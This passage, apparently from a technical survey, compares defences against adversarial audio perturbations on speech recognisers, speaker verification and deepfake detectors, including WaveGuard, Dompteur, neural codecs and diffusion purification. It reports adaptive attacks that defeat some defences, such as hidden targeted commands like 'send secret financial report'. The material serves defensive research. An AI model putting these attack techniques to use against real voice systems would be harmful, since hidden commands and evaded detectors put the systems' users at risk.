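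The designers tried five alterations. Three are simple: storing each sample in 6 bits, reducing the sampling rate to 6,000 samples a second and then restoring it, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. The fourth computes 80 mel energies per frame, discards everything else and rebuilds the waveform, which requires estimating the missing phase. The fifth, linear predictive coding, represents each 25 ms of audio as a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then rebuilds the sound by passing random noise through that filter.

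Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, all five versions classified at least 98.5% of recordings correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 83% and 92% on a universal perturbation meant only to introduce errors into the transcript, because the resulting transcript is often close to the true one. The mel version was the most accurate on that attack.

The designers then attacked their own defence by searching for perturbations that would make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence both before and after the alteration. They passed gradients through the alteration during the search. The limit in the table is the most that any sample could change, in 16-bit units. The peak is the largest change in each perturbation they found, averaged across those perturbations.

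| Alteration | Limit | Peak | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 500 | 81 | |
| Frequency filtering | 500 | 92 | 0.45 |
| 6-bit samples | 500 | 215 | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | 0.94 |
| Mel features and back | 500 | 500 | 0.97 |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | 0.21 |
| Mel features and back | 4,000 | 2,461 | 0.48 |

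An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked recordings' transcripts usually changed less than those of ordinary recordings. The three simple alterations failed completely. The attacker could also defeat the mel version, but only with a perturbation that people would easily hear. Its peak was about 30 times as high as without the defence, or 18% of the recording's own peak.

Some of this resistance may come from a weak attack. The attacker has to pass gradients through a step that estimates phase over many rounds. The simplest approximation, which treats the alteration as if it changed nothing, failed on the mel version, so the designers wrote a differentiable copy instead. A better search might still find quieter perturbations.

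False alarms are also a concern. At the 500 limit, the mel version was 95.5% accurate. If it was wrong equally often on attacked and ordinary recordings, it would raise 450 false alarms in 10,000 ordinary commands. A defender can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more attacks.

The same approach works for speaker verification. *NCCR* describes a version that compares the speaker's score before and after a vocoder rebuilds the audio from mel features. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) uses rebuilding to clean the audio instead of flagging it. The method adds noise to the mel spectrogram before turning it back into sound, and the paper reports better resistance to strong white-box attacks than with randomized smoothing.

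### Removing what people cannot hear

*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) removes sound that people can't hear before it reaches the recogniser. Its aim is to make successful attacks audible rather than to stop every attack.

Some sounds are too faint to hear even in silence, and a loud sound can hide a fainter one close to it in frequency or time. The MPEG-1 audio standard includes a model of these effects, which gives a hearing threshold H for each frequency k in each frame n. Dompteur keeps a value S of the short-time Fourier transform only if

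$$|S(n,k)| > H(n,k) + \Phi$$

with levels in decibels, and sets every other value to zero. The margin Φ controls how much is lost. At zero, the filter removes only what the model predicts people can't hear, while a positive margin also removes some faint audible sound. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained Kaldi on speech filtered in this way. The word error rate was 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi on unfiltered speech. For the retrained version, it was 6.10% with a margin of 0 dB and 7.83% with a margin of 14 dB. Retraining was necessary because ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 8.74% on filtered speech. It had evidently learned to use sounds that people can't hear.

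They then attacked with full knowledge of the filters, trying to make the speech recognizer transcribe each of 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". The SNR in this table is averaged over 16 ms segments, so it isn't directly comparable with the SNR of a whole recording.

| System | Successful attacks | Average SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
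| Margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | |

At a margin of 0 dB, the filter barely helped. At larger margins, attacks failed more often, and the successful ones were much louder. The paper's main figure, a 24 dB increase in noise, compares attacks at a 12 dB margin, where only two succeeded, with attacks on ordinary Kaldi that hid the perturbation below the hearing threshold. In a listening test, 355 people could easily distinguish attacks on Dompteur from both the original recordings and attacks on ordinary Kaldi. They noticed the noise, but this doesn't mean they understood the hidden sentence.

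The attack's failures at 14 dB may also make the filter look more protective than it is. The attack sets the gradient to zero wherever the filter has removed a sound, so the gradient gives the search no indication that making the sound louder would get it past the filter. An attack using a smooth version of the threshold might succeed more often. The filter also doesn't help against commands that people hear as noise, because those are already loud.

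The same filter could precede either kind of front end. It works on the STFT, and an inverse transform can turn the result back into a waveform for SincNet or wav2vec 2.0. This would restore traces of the removed sounds, because overlapping frames share samples. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the method applies to any speech recogniser, but they tested it only on Kaldi, which takes the logarithm of the spectrum. The filter might help logarithmic front ends more, since it removes the faint sounds in quiet bands that a logarithm amplifies.

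### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into a short series of codes and rebuilds the sound from them. Many codecs choose the codes in stages. The first stage picks the closest match from a list, called a codebook, and each later stage uses another codebook to approximate the remaining error. With few codebooks, the codec loses fine detail, which may include the attacker's perturbation.

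Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three codecs in front of Whisper (a log-mel model) and wav2vec 2.0 (a waveform model). The first two columns of figures give word error rates when the attacker didn't know about the codec and could change each sample by at most 0.1% of the recording's peak. The last two give the rates when the attacker knew about the codec and the limit was 0.5%. The row without a codec shows an ordinary attack at each limit.

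| Cleaning step | Whisper, unaware | wav2vec 2.0, unaware | Whisper, aware | wav2vec 2.0, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 | 76.8 | 17.4 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 59.2 | 21.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The neural codecs look like excellent defenses, but the Whisper results are suspicious. An attacker who knew about the codec and could make changes five times as large did less damage than one who didn't know about it. By Athalye and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests the informed attack had poor gradients. The attack computed them as if the codec left the audio unchanged, which ignores how the codec chooses its codes.

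Prescott and colleagues built a better attack that replaces each choice of code with a weighted average of nearby codes during the search, though the final test still used the real codec. When the codec used a small or medium number of codebooks, this attack caused substantially higher error rates than the first informed attack. A medium number had seemed best against an unaware attacker, but that advantage largely disappeared. The attacks only tried to spoil transcripts, and Prescott and colleagues don't claim to have found the worst case. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that lossy compression is not a reliable defence, because attacks designed with codecs in mind can survive it.

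### Diffusion models for deepfake detectors

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps. To clean a recording, the defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. This is risky for a deepfake detector, because cleaning may also remove the faint traces that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech.

In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) therefore clean most recordings only as a test. They clean each one lightly and compare the detector's score before and after. If the score falls sharply towards "fake", they clean the original more strongly and use the new score. Otherwise the detector judges the unaltered recording. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for three raw-waveform detectors. Ranges cover three white-box attacks.

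| Detector | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence, attacker unaware | Attack with defence, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2 | 46.5–61.9 | 2.1–5.0 | 25.0 |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3 | 20.7–26.5 | 1.6–4.6 | 13.3 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2 | 38.5–57.5 | 15.7–21.4 | Not tested |

The defence added less than one percentage point to the error rate on unattacked recordings. It also ranked first overall among the ten defences compared when the attacker was unaware of them. When the informed attacker kept the change in score just below the alarm level, the test flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, down from over 90%.

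Storing samples less precisely, one of WaveGuard's simple alterations, did better than diffusion on AASIST against an informed attacker, with an error rate of 16.7%. Yet WaveGuard's designers had easily broken that alteration on DeepSpeech. The tasks differ, and Kayhan and Yan's informed attack took 20 steps, while WaveGuard's designers took up to 5,000. Kayhan and Yan also used the gradient shortcut that gave misleading results in the first codec tests. They acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage.

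The method is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took 8 to 15 seconds on average for an ordinary recording, depending on the detector, and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one.

A diffusion cleaner adds noise to audio and then slowly removes it, but speaker verification may not need the removal step. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that adding noise alone gave nearly all the protection of a full diffusion cleaner. They trained a network to choose noise that preserves the speaker's identity, and it processes a second of audio in about 14 milliseconds. They report competitive results on four speaker-verification models, including against attackers who knew about the defence.

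Adding random noise as a defence can do much more harm to deepfake detection. In Kayhan and Yan's tests, it raised the error rate on unattacked recordings from 1.2% to 9.8% for AASIST and from 2.2% to 24.4% for Res-TSSDNet, but only from 1.3% to 1.7% for RawGAT-ST. All three take raw audio, so the input type alone doesn't determine how much a defence raises a detector's error rate.

### Does any defence suit one kind of front end?

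In the closest test, reported in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) altered attacked clips and counted how many were then classified correctly. They used the two DenseNets from the earlier comparison, one taking log-mel features and the other raw audio. Downsampling from 32 kHz to 20 kHz and back corrected about 97% of attacks on the raw-audio network but only 72% on the log-mel network. White noise at 20 dB SNR worked best for the log-mel network, correcting 98%.

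Resampling removes everything above 10,000 Hz. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the log-mel network gives less weight to high frequencies, so losing them matters less. Perturbations for the raw-audio network probably relied more on that range. But the attacker didn't know about the resampling, and one who did could keep the perturbation below 10,000 Hz. The result reflects the frequencies these attacks used and doesn't establish that raw-audio models are easier to defend.

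Prescott and colleagues' tests give a less controlled comparison. Neural codecs helped both recognisers against the unaware attacker. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but made wav2vec 2.0's transcripts worse than the attack alone had, probably because such low bit rates damaged the speech. The two recognisers also differ in architecture and training, so the front end may not explain the different results.

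None of the studies described here tested the same cleaning or detection step on two networks that differ only in their front end, using attacks made with full knowledge of that step. WaveGuard's adaptive tests used only DeepSpeech, which takes MFCCs; Dompteur's used only Kaldi; and Kayhan and Yan's used only raw-waveform detectors. Uddin and colleagues' adversarial training gave neither kind of input a clear advantage. Nielsen and Tan left the use of learned features for attack detection to future work.

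These defences probably work differently with raw-waveform and MFCC systems. Kayhan and Yan's method cleans only the strength of each frequency and reuses the original phase, so a raw-waveform detector still receives any changes the attacker made to the phase. An MFCC detector would ignore most of them. WaveGuard's mel version instead discards the phase and estimates a new one. In front of a raw-waveform recogniser, that might disrupt more attacks, but it might also change more transcripts of ordinary speech and cause more false alarms.
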